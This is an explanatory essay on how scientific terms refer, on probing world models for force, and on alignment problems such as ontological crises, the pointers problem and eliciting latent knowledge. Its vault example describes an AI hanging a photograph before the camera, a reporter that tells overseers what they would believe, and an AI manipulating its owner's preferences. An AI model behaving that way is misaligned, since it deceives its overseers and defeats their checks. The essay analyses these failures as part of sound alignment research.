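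To a logician, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs. Four objects can be lined up in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and each line corresponds to a set of six pairs. The line spoon, plate, tumbler, mug, for example, is the set {(spoon, plate), (spoon, tumbler), (spoon, mug), (plate, tumbler), (plate, mug), (tumbler, mug)}. This set exists because the objects exist, whatever they are like. The sentence would be just as true of four numbers or four days, so we learn from it only how many objects there are.

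The mathematician Max Newman published this objection in 1928, and it applies to any structure and not only to lines. If we draw any pattern of arrows between dots and assign one object to each dot, the pairs of objects joined by arrows form a relation with that pattern. Newman's target was Bertrand Russell, who had argued the year before that science reveals only the structure of the world behind our perceptions. Newman replied that in that case we could learn nothing about that world except the number of things in it. (The permutation argument is a close relative, but it starts from an interpretation that already works and shuffles its objects.)

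Mending the balance brings back law 4, and with it the possibility of being wrong.

| Results on the balance | Orders that fit | Ramsey sentence | What M names, by Lewis's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 24 | true | nothing |
| mug sinks against tumbler | 12 | true | nothing |
| mug against tumbler, tumbler against spoon | 4 | true | nothing |
| the same two, and plate against mug | 1 | true | the order plate, mug, tumbler, spoon |
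| the same two, and spoon against mug | 0 | false | nothing |

A single observable term is enough to give the Ramsey sentence content, as the bottom row shows, but all of that content concerns the pans. The sentence is true exactly when the results don't run in a circle. If the theory is also meant to be about mass, as whatever makes the pans go down, the Ramsey sentence does not yet capture that.

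### What each reply costs

If we allow several interpretations, as Carnap does, some sentences are neither true nor false. In the third row of the table, the plate can still go in any of four places in the order of mass. "The mug is more massive than the spoon" is true in all four orders, so we can call it true. "The plate is more massive than the mug" is true in one and false in three, so we can't call it true or false. If the family has told the robot to keep the most massive object on the bottom shelf, the rule doesn't determine whether the plate goes there until somebody weighs it.

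Lewis's definition avoids this, but it is very strict. In the third row, somebody has made two useful measurements, but M still names nothing. Most sciences have similarly incomplete measurements. Nobody has measured the temperature of every object, for example. A false law is a worse problem than missing measurements, because nothing fits a description that is partly wrong. Read strictly, the definition implies that early physicists who were mistaken about electrons were not talking about anything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a description theory therefore needs a way to weigh a description's parts against each other.

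Lewis's own solution was the restriction he had proposed against Putnam, which Gerhard Schurz applied to theoretical terms in 2005. Under this restriction, "there is a relation" covers only *natural* relations, which mark real similarities and differences. The line spoon, plate, tumbler, mug probably corresponds to no such relation, while the order by mass does. The Ramsey sentence can then be false even if the weighings never run in a circle, because it now requires a natural relation underlying them. But this solution requires the world to be already divided into natural and miscellaneous relations, and no weighing can show us where the division lies. It may also leave more than one candidate, because within one kitchen the order by mass is also the order by weight.

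Carnap had tried something similar in 1928, as Rothschild explains in *Structure, Knowledge, and Ostension*. Carnap wanted to describe everything in science by its structure alone, without pointing at anything. His example was a railway map without names. We might identify each station by its connections, then add the town's population and history. If two stations still had identical descriptions, Carnap concluded, they would be indistinguishable for science, even though a traveller could stand in one of them and say "I am here and not there". His system rested on a single relation of resemblance between experiences, which he also tried to identify by its structure. He found that countless artificial relations had the same structure, so he had to add that he meant one of the "founded" relations. Rothschild calls this ad hoc, and suspects that the only way to explain which relations are founded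 is to point at some.

Rothschild argues that Newman's objection works against a scientist who claims only that *there is* a relation with a certain structure, but not against one who claims that *this* relation, the one the laboratory has been investigating, has that structure. We can refer to something without a description that singles it out. Someone with amnesia, like John at the safe, can know "I am in pain" without knowing anything else about who they are. Pointing can also involve more than a single gesture. A walker can put a finger on a map and say "I am here", but has to use the map to settle which way round it goes. Rothschild thinks that scientists similarly fix what "mass" refers to through their practice as a whole. He claims only that pointing played a part in how the word got its meaning, not that the word contains a hidden "this".

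This is the most convincing reply for anyone who has a balance, and it fits how people learn the word. But it has the usual difficulties of defining a word by pointing. Somebody who puts a mug on the pan and says "that is what I mean by mass" has also pointed at its weight. To separate the two, they would need to do something else, such as take a spring scale to the Moon, where the mug's weight changes but its mass doesn't. Russell could not have used this reply, because he allowed people to point only at what they experience.

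### A transformer trained on orbits

A neural network that learns from recorded measurements is given only observable quantities, not a theory. If it learns to predict well, it might have found the theory's hidden quantities on its own. Machine-learning researchers call such quantities *latent variables*, meaning that a model uses them to explain the data although they don't appear in the data.

The history of astronomy offers a test. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let him predict where planets would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that acts between any two bodies:

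F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses describe only orbits, whereas Newton's force law also applies to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicted orbits as well as Kepler's ellipses do had also learned Newton's law.

They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded each body's position at intervals of either a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of numbered tokens, and trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. The network had 109 million parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens, none of which represented masses or forces.

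On solar systems that were not in its training data, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of always predicting that the planet would not move.

To find out what the network's predictions were based on, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on a new task and examined how it generalised. As with the word "dax", a learner with the right concepts should need only a few examples, so a network that already describes a solar system by masses, distances and velocities should quickly learn a simple function of those quantities. The researchers made 100 sets of 100 examples, each set with its own simple function, and trained a separate copy of the network on each set. For comparison, they used an "oracle", a simple program that received the true masses, distances and velocities.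 The copies often gave similar answers for systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

They then trained the network to estimate force itself, using the planets of our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1% of the positions, and its estimates for the other 99% were poor. In a larger version with about 10,000 simulated systems, the network learned to estimate the size of the force. For each of five different samples of these systems, a formula-finding program then searched for the equation that best matched the network's estimates.

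| Sample | Formula that best matched the network's forces | Quantities in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) | distance, one mass |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | one mass |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | one mass |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | distance, one mass |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | one mass |

None of the formulas contains both masses and the distance, and three leave out the distance. The same program found Newton's law all five times when it was given the oracle's estimates. The formulas show that the network's estimates followed no single law, but we shouldn't take them as a record of what the network computes. The program could build equations only from a few operations, including sines and cosines, and it will fit an odd formula to any set of bad estimates.

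Real suns are so much heavier than planets that their motion hardly matters, which might explain the network's poor result. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and gave it two examples from every orbit it would have to complete. It did no better, and in its best formula the force fell off exponentially with distance.

They use a parallel experiment with the board game Othello to explain how a model can predict well without understanding. Networks that had learned to predict legal moves often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. The networks had learned only as much about the board as their training task required. Likewise, many internal descriptions of a solar system could give the right positions, just as 24 orders fitted four objects that nobody had weighed.

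### Was the force there all along?

*From Observation to Insight* (2026) cites the orbit experiment as evidence that models often fail to internalise mechanisms even when they predict well. Two other papers from 2026 weaken this conclusion.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network. Each of the 7,000 bins started as a random list of numbers, so the network had to learn that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. The published network had learned this only partly, and a circular orbit appeared in its internal numbers as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions for two bodies, a network cannot work out the distance between them, which it needs to calculate the force. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own networks plain coordinates and added random noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

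The networks made good predictions, but whether a network represented force depended on how many past positions it could use. The test was a *linear probe*, which tries to calculate a quantity, here force, as a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers.

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Size and shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

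The reason is easiest to see in an approximate formula for the next position:

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only two positions can get everything on the right-hand side from them except the acceleration, so it has to compute the acceleration, which is force divided by mass. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve. In these experiments, networks with longer histories made smaller errors, so training for prediction alone favoured Kepler's ellipses. Researchers got networks to compute Newtonian forces by shortening the history.

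The simulated problem is simpler than the original, though, because the sun always had the same mass. The acceleration therefore depended only on the planet's position, and the networks never had to infer a mass, which Newton's law also requires.

In the other paper, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeat the orbit experiment and argue that the extra training destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They try to recover the force vector in 50 sets of simulated orbits outside the range of the training data.

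| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unaltered network | 0.91 | 25% |
| The whole network, trained further on forces | 0.05 | 82% |

In the data for the extra training, the sun always had the same mass. According to Internò and colleagues, the network adapted to these narrow data by discarding information it had held about speed and distance. Extra training can also make a network seem to have already known something it hadn't. In a simulation of a supernova, the original network predicted badly and the linear probe found almost nothing, but further training raised the correlation to 0.71 by teaching the network the answer.

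This is good evidence that the unaltered network held a fair amount of information about force, but it doesn't explain all of the earlier results. Vafa and colleagues took their five formulas from a network trained on thousands of systems whose suns had different masses, so narrow data are less likely to explain those formulas. An average error of 25% is also much too large for a law of physics.

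Newman's objection helps explain what a probe can establish. If a network's internal numbers differ whenever the force differs, then *some* function must turn those numbers into the force, just as some relation always orders four objects. Finding such a function shows nothing unless researchers limit the functions they will accept. Internò and colleagues accepted only weighted sums, with the same weights at every moment. When they allowed different weights at different moments, the correlation rose to 0.96, but they treated this as weaker evidence because the probe might then be doing some of the physics itself. The limit to weighted sums serves the same purpose as Lewis's limit to natural relations, and it has a similar drawback, since a network could store force in a more complicated form and still use it well.

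Even a successful probe doesn't show that the network *uses* what the probe finds. Vafa and colleagues had made this point in defence of their own method. A probe may be able to read many descriptions of the same situation from a network's internal numbers, but only the network's behaviour on new tasks shows which ones it uses. Both groups may therefore be right. The information about force was there, but the network did not use it when it had to learn something new.

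Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tried building physics into their networks. When they trained an orbit network to report each planet's angular momentum (a quantity that stays constant along an orbit) as well as its next position, its long forecasts improved. They also trained networks on pictures of swinging pendulums. Over 20 seconds, a network that forecast frame by frame was wrong about the pendulum's angle by 0.88 radians on average, while one that calculated the motion from a learned energy function was wrong by 0.22. But they warn that a better estimate of a physical quantity at one moment did not automatically make long forecasts more reliable, because the quantity had to be used in the prediction.

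Results for video models are more encouraging. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that five of six pretrained video models, given two seconds of earlier footage, reproduced physical laws at all three levels of its tests, although they had not been trained specifically on physics. It adds that a model that has learned a law can still produce a wrong video if it infers the present situation incorrectly.

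Language models are trained on text about Newton, so the question becomes whether they can apply the concept of force rather than discover it. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 a planet's positions and a few of the force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the missing values were poor, but all three models are now out of date and the test covered only five solar systems. The more recent *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) is a set of artificial worlds with unfamiliar physics. After 16 rounds of experiments in one of these worlds, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote down a gravitational force inversely proportional to distance instead of to its square, and explained the role of each body. This is a single published example, so it doesn't show how often the agent succeeds. But the agent was doing what Rothschild describes, since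 it could intervene in the world and name what it was investigating, whereas the orbit network only received recordings.

### A rule that mentions force

Suppose engineers use the orbit network to steer a spacecraft that must never go where the sun's pull exceeds a certain limit. The network forecasts positions, so it can check a rule about positions directly. For a rule about force, the engineers have to connect the word "force" to something inside the network, and the obvious way is to train it on examples of forces. If the result behaves like the formula in the second row of the table, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), the estimated pull depends only on a mass and is the same at every distance. The rule then allows the craft to go either everywhere or nowhere. The original network's forecasts of the craft's position would still be excellent, so checking them would not reveal the problem.

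The household robot with the ten-newton rule might likewise predict in great detail how cups tilt, slide and break without having any quantity that corresponds to force. Its engineers could fit a probe to its world model, using measured forces as examples. They would then have to test the probe on unfamiliar cups and grips, because the accuracy of the robot's other predictions does not guarantee that the probe is right.

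They could also build the mechanics into the world model, as Christou and colleagues did with the pendulums, so that a wrong force would produce a wrong prediction that people could notice. This works only where people already have the theory. Safety rules also mention "harm", and nobody has a theory of harm as precise as mechanics.

For the cup, a pressure sensor in the gripper is simpler. It does for "force" what the balance did for "more massive than", and it doesn't depend on what the world model has learned. But it measures only the force at the robot's own fingers, at the moment of contact. It can't measure in advance how hard a planned grip will press, or how hard a stack of plates is pressing on the cup at the bottom of the sink. The robot still has to predict those forces, and it can apply the family's rule only as accurately as it predicts them.

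## Protecting a diamond: goals about objects that the agent's model may redescribe

A sensor can measure force, but most goals concern objects, and it is harder to say what an AI should measure for those goals. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, often use the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI controls the vault's doors and robot arms, and its goal is to keep the diamond there. A camera shows the owner the pedestal where the diamond lies.

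If the designers define this goal in terms of the camera's images, the AI can reach it without a diamond. If they define it in terms of the diamond, the goal depends on a world model that contains diamonds, and an AI that keeps learning may replace that model with one that doesn't.

### A photograph in front of the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an AI with two parts. One predicts what the cameras and other sensors will show, and the other searches for actions that lead to predicted futures that look good to people. Suppose a burglar is on the way and the AI has time for only one of these actions:

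| Action | Chance that the camera shows a diamond at dawn | Chance that the diamond is in the vault at dawn |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the inner door | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Hang a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera | 0.99 | 0.60 |

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. If the number is 1 when the camera shows a diamond and 0 otherwise, the AI hangs up the photograph, but if it is 1 when the diamond is in the vault, the AI locks the door. Both versions can have the same world model and can correctly predict that the photograph makes a theft more likely, but the theft doesn't lower the first version's utility because the camera still shows a diamond.

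### When the model no longer contains a diamond

Suppose the designers choose the second goal, which looks like the right one. The AI's world model has an entry for the diamond, which records whether it is in the vault, and the utility function reads that entry. After further training, the AI switches to a model that makes better predictions and describes only particles. The new model's *ontology*, the kinds of things and properties it uses to describe the world, doesn't include diamonds, so the utility function no longer has an entry to read.

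A programmer could try to repair the goal by defining a diamond as carbon atoms in a certain lattice. But then the AI could let the burglar take the stone, as long as he left a diamond-tipped drill behind.

Peter de Blanc called this situation an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In his example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its goal refers to the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its model may no longer contain atoms as clearly defined objects.

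De Blanc points out that a goal about sensor readings avoids the crisis, because the possible readings stay the same whatever the model. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter designed to maximise a reward signal, has a goal of this kind. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory, since people build agents to change the world and any signal is only a proxy for those changes. The camera goal would keep its meaning through every change of model, but the agent could still achieve it while the burglar took the diamond.

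### De Blanc's map between two models

De Blanc proposed translating the utility function from the old model to the new one. He considered only *finite-state models*, in which the world is always in one of n hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

The translation φ maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

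To find φ, de Blanc required each model to be able to stand in for the other. We start with a state of the new model, translate it into the old model with φ, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate that result back with a second map, ψ. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings. The best pair of maps makes this sum as small as possible:

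Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero when they match. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in the two terms with A. This version follows his explanation in the text.)

He tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small changes. The best of ten runs gave the map in the second column below. The last column applies the same map to a goal that de Blanc did not consider.

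| New square | Old square it maps to | New utility if the goal was old square 4 | New utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the agent goes to the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The other goal is harder because old square 3 was both the third square from the left and the second from the right, and in the new corridor those are different squares. The map matches old square 3 to the second from the right. If the programmer picked old square 3 because it was the third from the left, the agent will now stand in the wrong place, and nothing in either model could reveal the mistake.

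De Blanc also required the map to depend only on the structure of the models and not on the labels of their states, which brings back the problem of swapped objects. Suppose the vault holds the diamond and a glass copy, and the old model predicts exactly the same behaviour and sensor readings for both. Exchanging the two in the map leaves the sum unchanged, so the method cannot determine which object the goal was about.

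He called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. It also assumes the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. He presented it as a starting point for discussion and left unresolved how to treat continuous models or models with different time steps.

### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent translates its own goal when its model changes. An AI that works for a person has a similar difficulty even if its model never changes, because the goal comes from the person's model and the AI plans with its own. John Wentworth described this as the *pointers problem*.

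He treats the person as an ideal reasoner whose world model consists of variables X, linked by cause and effect. The person chooses the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | do(Xₐ = a)]

where u is the utility function and "do" means that the person sets the variable Xₐ by acting. Most of the variables in X are latent. The diamond's owner receives only light from a screen and infers the stone from it, but her utility depends on the stone. It also depends on where the stone really is and not on her estimate. If a thief replaced it with a perfect copy and she never found out, she would still have lost what she cared about.

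An AI that is trying to help her should maximise the same expectation over its own actions. If it calculates the expectation with her model, it inherits her mistakes, and her model may not even have a variable for hanging up photographs. If it uses a better model with different variables Z, then u(X) has no value until we specify X in terms of Z. The pointers problem is to determine which functions of Z, if any, correspond to the latent variables in her model, and what "correspond" means.

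In some cases no such function exists, as in Wentworth's example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. The AI also cannot solve the problem by asking the person to rank pictures of possible futures, because people rank the pictures by what they notice in them. An AI that learned from the owner's rankings could conclude that she objects only to thefts that show up in the pictures.

This problem remains with large language models. Learning from human text how people use the word "diamond" may well give an AI a variable that corresponds to the owner's, but her instructions also have to make the AI *act* on that variable. An AI that learns to get her approval can understand perfectly what she means by "diamond" and still hang up the photograph.

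### Whose translation?

In *The Pointers Problem*, a commentary on Wentworth's argument, Abram Demski separates several difficulties that people tend to treat as one. The background to all of them is Goodhart's law, which here means that a goal that is only approximately right usually leads to bad results when an agent pursues it hard enough. The right-hand column shows how his list applies to the vault.

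| Difficulty | In the vault |
|---|---|
| Amplified values: people cannot evaluate complicated options well | The owner cannot check every way in which a plan might endanger the stone |
| Compressed pointers: designers can supply only a little information about human values | They can write "protect what the owner cares about", but not a full list of what that is |
| Identifiability: many sets of values fit the same behaviour | The owner never visits the vault, so she may trust the AI or may not care about the stone |
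| Ontology mismatch: the AI's model lacks the things people value | The AI's model has particles and no diamond |
| Manipulation: the AI can make people's values easier to satisfy | The AI persuades the owner that she prefers glass |

Wentworth mainly had ontology mismatch in mind, and Demski illustrates it with depression. People talk about depression as one hidden condition that causes a set of symptoms. Many psychologists think it is instead a cluster of symptoms that reinforce each other. Suppose people could understand only the first description, and an AI used the second and had no variable for depression. The AI might know much better than they do how to relieve the symptoms, but they would be asking it to eliminate something its model doesn't contain.

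Wentworth suggested finding the most faithful translation between the two models. He accepted that translation fails in cases like the ghosts, but expected such cases to be fairly rare. Demski doubts that the best translation is always good enough to use, and he also thinks that studying the correspondence between two models is the wrong way to find the answer. How to translate depends partly on what the person wants, so nobody else should decide it for them.

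Suppose one owner bought her diamond as an investment, and another inherited hers from her grandmother. A fire threatens the vault, and the AI can save the value of the stone only by replacing it with an identical diamond. The investor loses nothing, but the other owner loses her grandmother's stone. Both owners may have the same simple model, with one entry for "the diamond", and the AI has the same particle model in both cases. Any method that uses only the owner's model and the AI's model would then have to give both owners the same translation.

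Demski proposes that the AI use models which, *by the person's own standards*, track the things they care about. A patient may believe that a psychiatrist can judge the severity of her depression better than she can, and a diamond's owner can trust a gemmologist's verdict over her own eyes without understanding crystals. In the owner's model, the gemmologist's verdict correlates with the truth about the stone. The AI should aim for that correlation rather than for agreement with her own estimate, which it could achieve by deceiving her.

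This still requires people to have standards for the new situation, and sometimes they don't. Demski imagines someone who avoids lying and murder, and explains both rules as ways to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. On learning that there are no ghosts, they might keep all their old rules, drop every rule they had justified by the ghosts, or try to work out which ones they would have adopted anyway. They may not trust their first reaction. An AI that can predict this reaction would still have to work out whether to follow it, and Demski thinks the person would need philosophical help.

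### Two ways to answer a question about the diamond

If the owner could ask the AI where the diamond is and get a truthful answer, she wouldn't need to find it in the AI's model herself. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wrote the 2021 report, called the problem of getting such an answer *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. Its announcement of the report, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

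In the Alignment Research Center's setup, a *predictor* forecasts what will happen in the vault, and designers train a second program, the *reporter*, to answer questions using the predictor's internal numbers. They want a *direct translator*, which finds the information about the diamond in those numbers and reports it. But training could also produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. The center's *ELK prize results* compares the two kinds of reporter by their answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

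| What the camera shows | What has happened | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| a diamond | the diamond is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| a diamond | somebody has taken it | "Yes" | "No" |

The designers can label only the cases they understand. In those cases a person's belief is correct, so both reporters get every answer right. The case in the second row could distinguish them, but people would label it wrongly. The labelled photographs of cups had the same ambiguity, but here the wrong reading is most harmful where the owner most needs the AI's help.

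One idea was to reward reporters whose answers are more variable. The direct translator can give different answers for identical pictures, so its answers depend more on the predictor's internal numbers. But ARC found that a human simulator could use those numbers as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, and then report on that situation. Its answers would vary just as much without being any more accurate.

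Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into a proof. They represent the environment and the AI's beliefs about it as two causal models. An answer is *truthful* if it matches the environment. It is *honest* if the AI's own model gives it at least as high a probability as any other answer:

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | observations) for every alternative y′

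Two theorems show why rewarding true answers can fail to produce an honest AI, even when the AI is capable and informed enough that its honest answers would be true. The first covers an evaluator whose mistakes follow a learnable pattern. Suppose that in 5 of 100 training cases a photograph hides the theft and the evaluator marks "Yes" as correct. An honest reporter scores 95, while one that predicts the evaluator's marks scores 100. Any AI that does as well as possible in training will therefore be the evaluation simulator, which is Friedl and colleagues' more general name for the human simulator.

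In the second theorem, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Both reporters now score 100. If the training method selects agents only by performance, it may produce the simulator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and real training methods also favor other properties, such as simplicity. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine how the reporter computes its answers.

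Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so their AI already has a variable for the diamond. The impossibility result therefore doesn't depend on ontology mismatch. They leave open what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the AI's model.

Some researchers hope to use the AI's latent knowledge without first solving the problem in general. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes to train a language model under evaluators of varying quality, tell it which level applies, and then ask it to act as if an ideal evaluator were watching. In support, it cites earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct and that their internal numbers contain information related to truth. The method assumes that the model will extend the trend from poor to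 good evaluators past the best one it encountered. The second impossibility theorem is a reason for caution, because the same training data also fit a model that takes "ideal" to mean the best evaluator it had.

### Concepts that another model must contain

The pointers problem would be easier if some concepts had to appear, in some form, in every good model of the same world. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove this for concepts that meet two conditions. They start from Quine's worry that models with very different contents can make identical predictions. In practice, though, babies learn a word from a handful of examples, and different neural networks seem to arrive at similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell ask what conditions guarantee such agreement.

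Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it satisfies both of these conditions:

- *Mediation*: once we know Λᴬ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λᴬ, and so is X₂ alone.

By the theorem, if Bob's variable also satisfies mediation, Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of his exactly when hers is a natural latent.

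In the vault, Alice could be the owner and Bob the AI. Let X₁ and X₂ be pictures from two cameras on opposite sides of the pedestal. Each picture clearly shows whether the diamond is there, and each has its own random noise. The presence of the diamond is then a natural latent, since either picture reveals it and it explains everything the pictures have in common. Suppose the AI's latent variables left it open whether the diamond was there. The AI could then find out from the first picture, and so learn something new about the second, which would violate mediation. The AI's variables must therefore determine whether the diamond is there, even if they are the positions of particles.

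The other half of the theorem holds because Bob can choose either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable. Once he knows X₁, he can learn nothing more from it about X₂, and the same is true with the two swapped. So if Alice's variable has to be a function of Bob's in every case, it has to be a function of each picture alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Both conditions can hold approximately. In one of the paper's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, and knowing the second result leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

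If somebody tampers with both cameras by hanging a photograph of the diamond in front of each, the pictures no longer show whether the stone is there. They still share the *appearance* of a diamond, so that is the concept the theorem guarantees the owner and the AI will have in common. If tampering is rare, the theorem's conditions still hold approximately. When a picture of a diamond is wrong one time in a hundred, only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain. But this is an average over what normally happens, and a planner that searches for ways to make the cameras show a diamond may find precisely the exceptions.

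Different observables may help. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas, in which any small chunk reveals the temperature, and distant chunks are independent once the temperature is known. Similarly, the atoms in either half of a stone show that it is diamond. A model of particles would then contain the *substance* diamond in some form. But identifying the substance doesn't identify the owner's stone, because the tip of the burglar's drill is also diamond, and the atoms don't show which stone came from the owner's grandmother.

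Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each fully determine some shared quantity and are independent once that quantity is known. The proofs also assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two observables, though they may disagree about everything else. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't show how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. A reporter trained on the owner's labels could therefore miss the right function even if the theorem guaranteed that there was one.

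The theory is still changing. A weaker *stochastic* version requires only that each of the three variables, X₁, X₂ and Λ, makes the other two independent. It is fairly easy to test for in data but gives less satisfying guarantees. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claimed that whenever the weaker kind exists, the stronger kind does too, even when the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell's post introducing their 2025 paper, also called *Natural Latents*, relied on this result, and they later added a note that the proof had a fatal flaw. A new post making the same claim, with "Redux" in its title, appeared on 11 August 2026. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't depend on this claim, but the claim affects how widely the theorem applies.

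### Meaning from what a symbol is for

Another approach is to look at a symbol's history instead of the structure of the models. According to *teleosemantics*, a theory from the philosophy of mind and language, a symbol is about whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. A city map and the city carry equal amounts of information about each other, so information alone cannot explain why the map is about the city and not the other way round. Teleosemantics explains this by the fact that mapmakers changed the map to fit the city.

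The theory helps with the vault because it allows a symbol to keep its meaning when everything around it changes. The new model may have no entry called "diamond", but if training has adjusted some pattern of its internal numbers to follow the stone, that pattern is about the stone. The theory can also distinguish the grandmother's diamond from an identical one, if the process was tracking that particular stone.

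All this assumes that some process optimised for the diamond, and training may leave that unclear. As long as the labels on the training videos are correct, we could describe training as optimising the reporter's answers to reflect either the diamond or what people believe. Teleosemantics therefore doesn't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator either.

If we break the tie by appealing to what the designers intended, the meaning of the AI's symbols depends on the designers' thoughts, and we then have to explain what makes those thoughts about diamonds. A defender can answer that this chain of explanation ends somewhere, because some optimisation, such as natural selection, needs no mind. That answer may be philosophically adequate, but it gives engineers little they can use.

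Another objection concerns agents that choose every statement for its effects. If such an agent says "the diamond is safe" only to keep the owner calm, it never optimised the sentence for accuracy. On a strict reading, the sentence then has no meaning in the teleosemantic sense. One reply is that accuracy is often a useful subgoal, so even such an agent can optimise some of its statements to be true. As a way to protect the diamond, teleosemantics remains an informal idea. It describes what we would like to be true of the AI's symbols but includes no training method that would make it true.

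### A goal with no diamond in it

Orthogonal, a small alignment research organisation founded in 2023, wanted to avoid concepts like "diamond". It argued that a goal which points to something inside an AI's model will fail when the AI learns enough to reorganise that model, or when it builds a successor. It proposed instead a goal written entirely in mathematics, with no words for the AI to interpret. The goal was meant to lead a calculator with unlimited computing power to take desirable actions, which a real AI would then have to approximate.

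Nobody can write human values as a formula, so a mathematical goal has to refer to people indirectly. Orthogonal's best candidate was QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"). A person receives a computer file containing a question and later saves an answer in a second file. The goal describes possible worlds as computations and locates the two files in them as patterns of data. It then uses what the second file would have contained, had the first contained a different question, to determine how to score the AI's actions. If the person would want the grandmother's diamond protected, these hypothetical answers have to reflect that.

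Hanging a photograph in front of the camera doesn't help an AI with this goal, because the goal never mentions what the camera shows. The proposal depends on finding the file. A file of 1,000 random bits is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, so the same pattern is very unlikely to occur by chance. But a pattern of physical states represents a file only under some code, and, as in Newman's objection, a complicated enough code would let us find the file in any large enough collection of particles. QACI therefore favours simple codes, as Lewis favoured natural relations. Backups are another problem, because changing the question in one copy but not in another might confuse the person who is supposed to answer.

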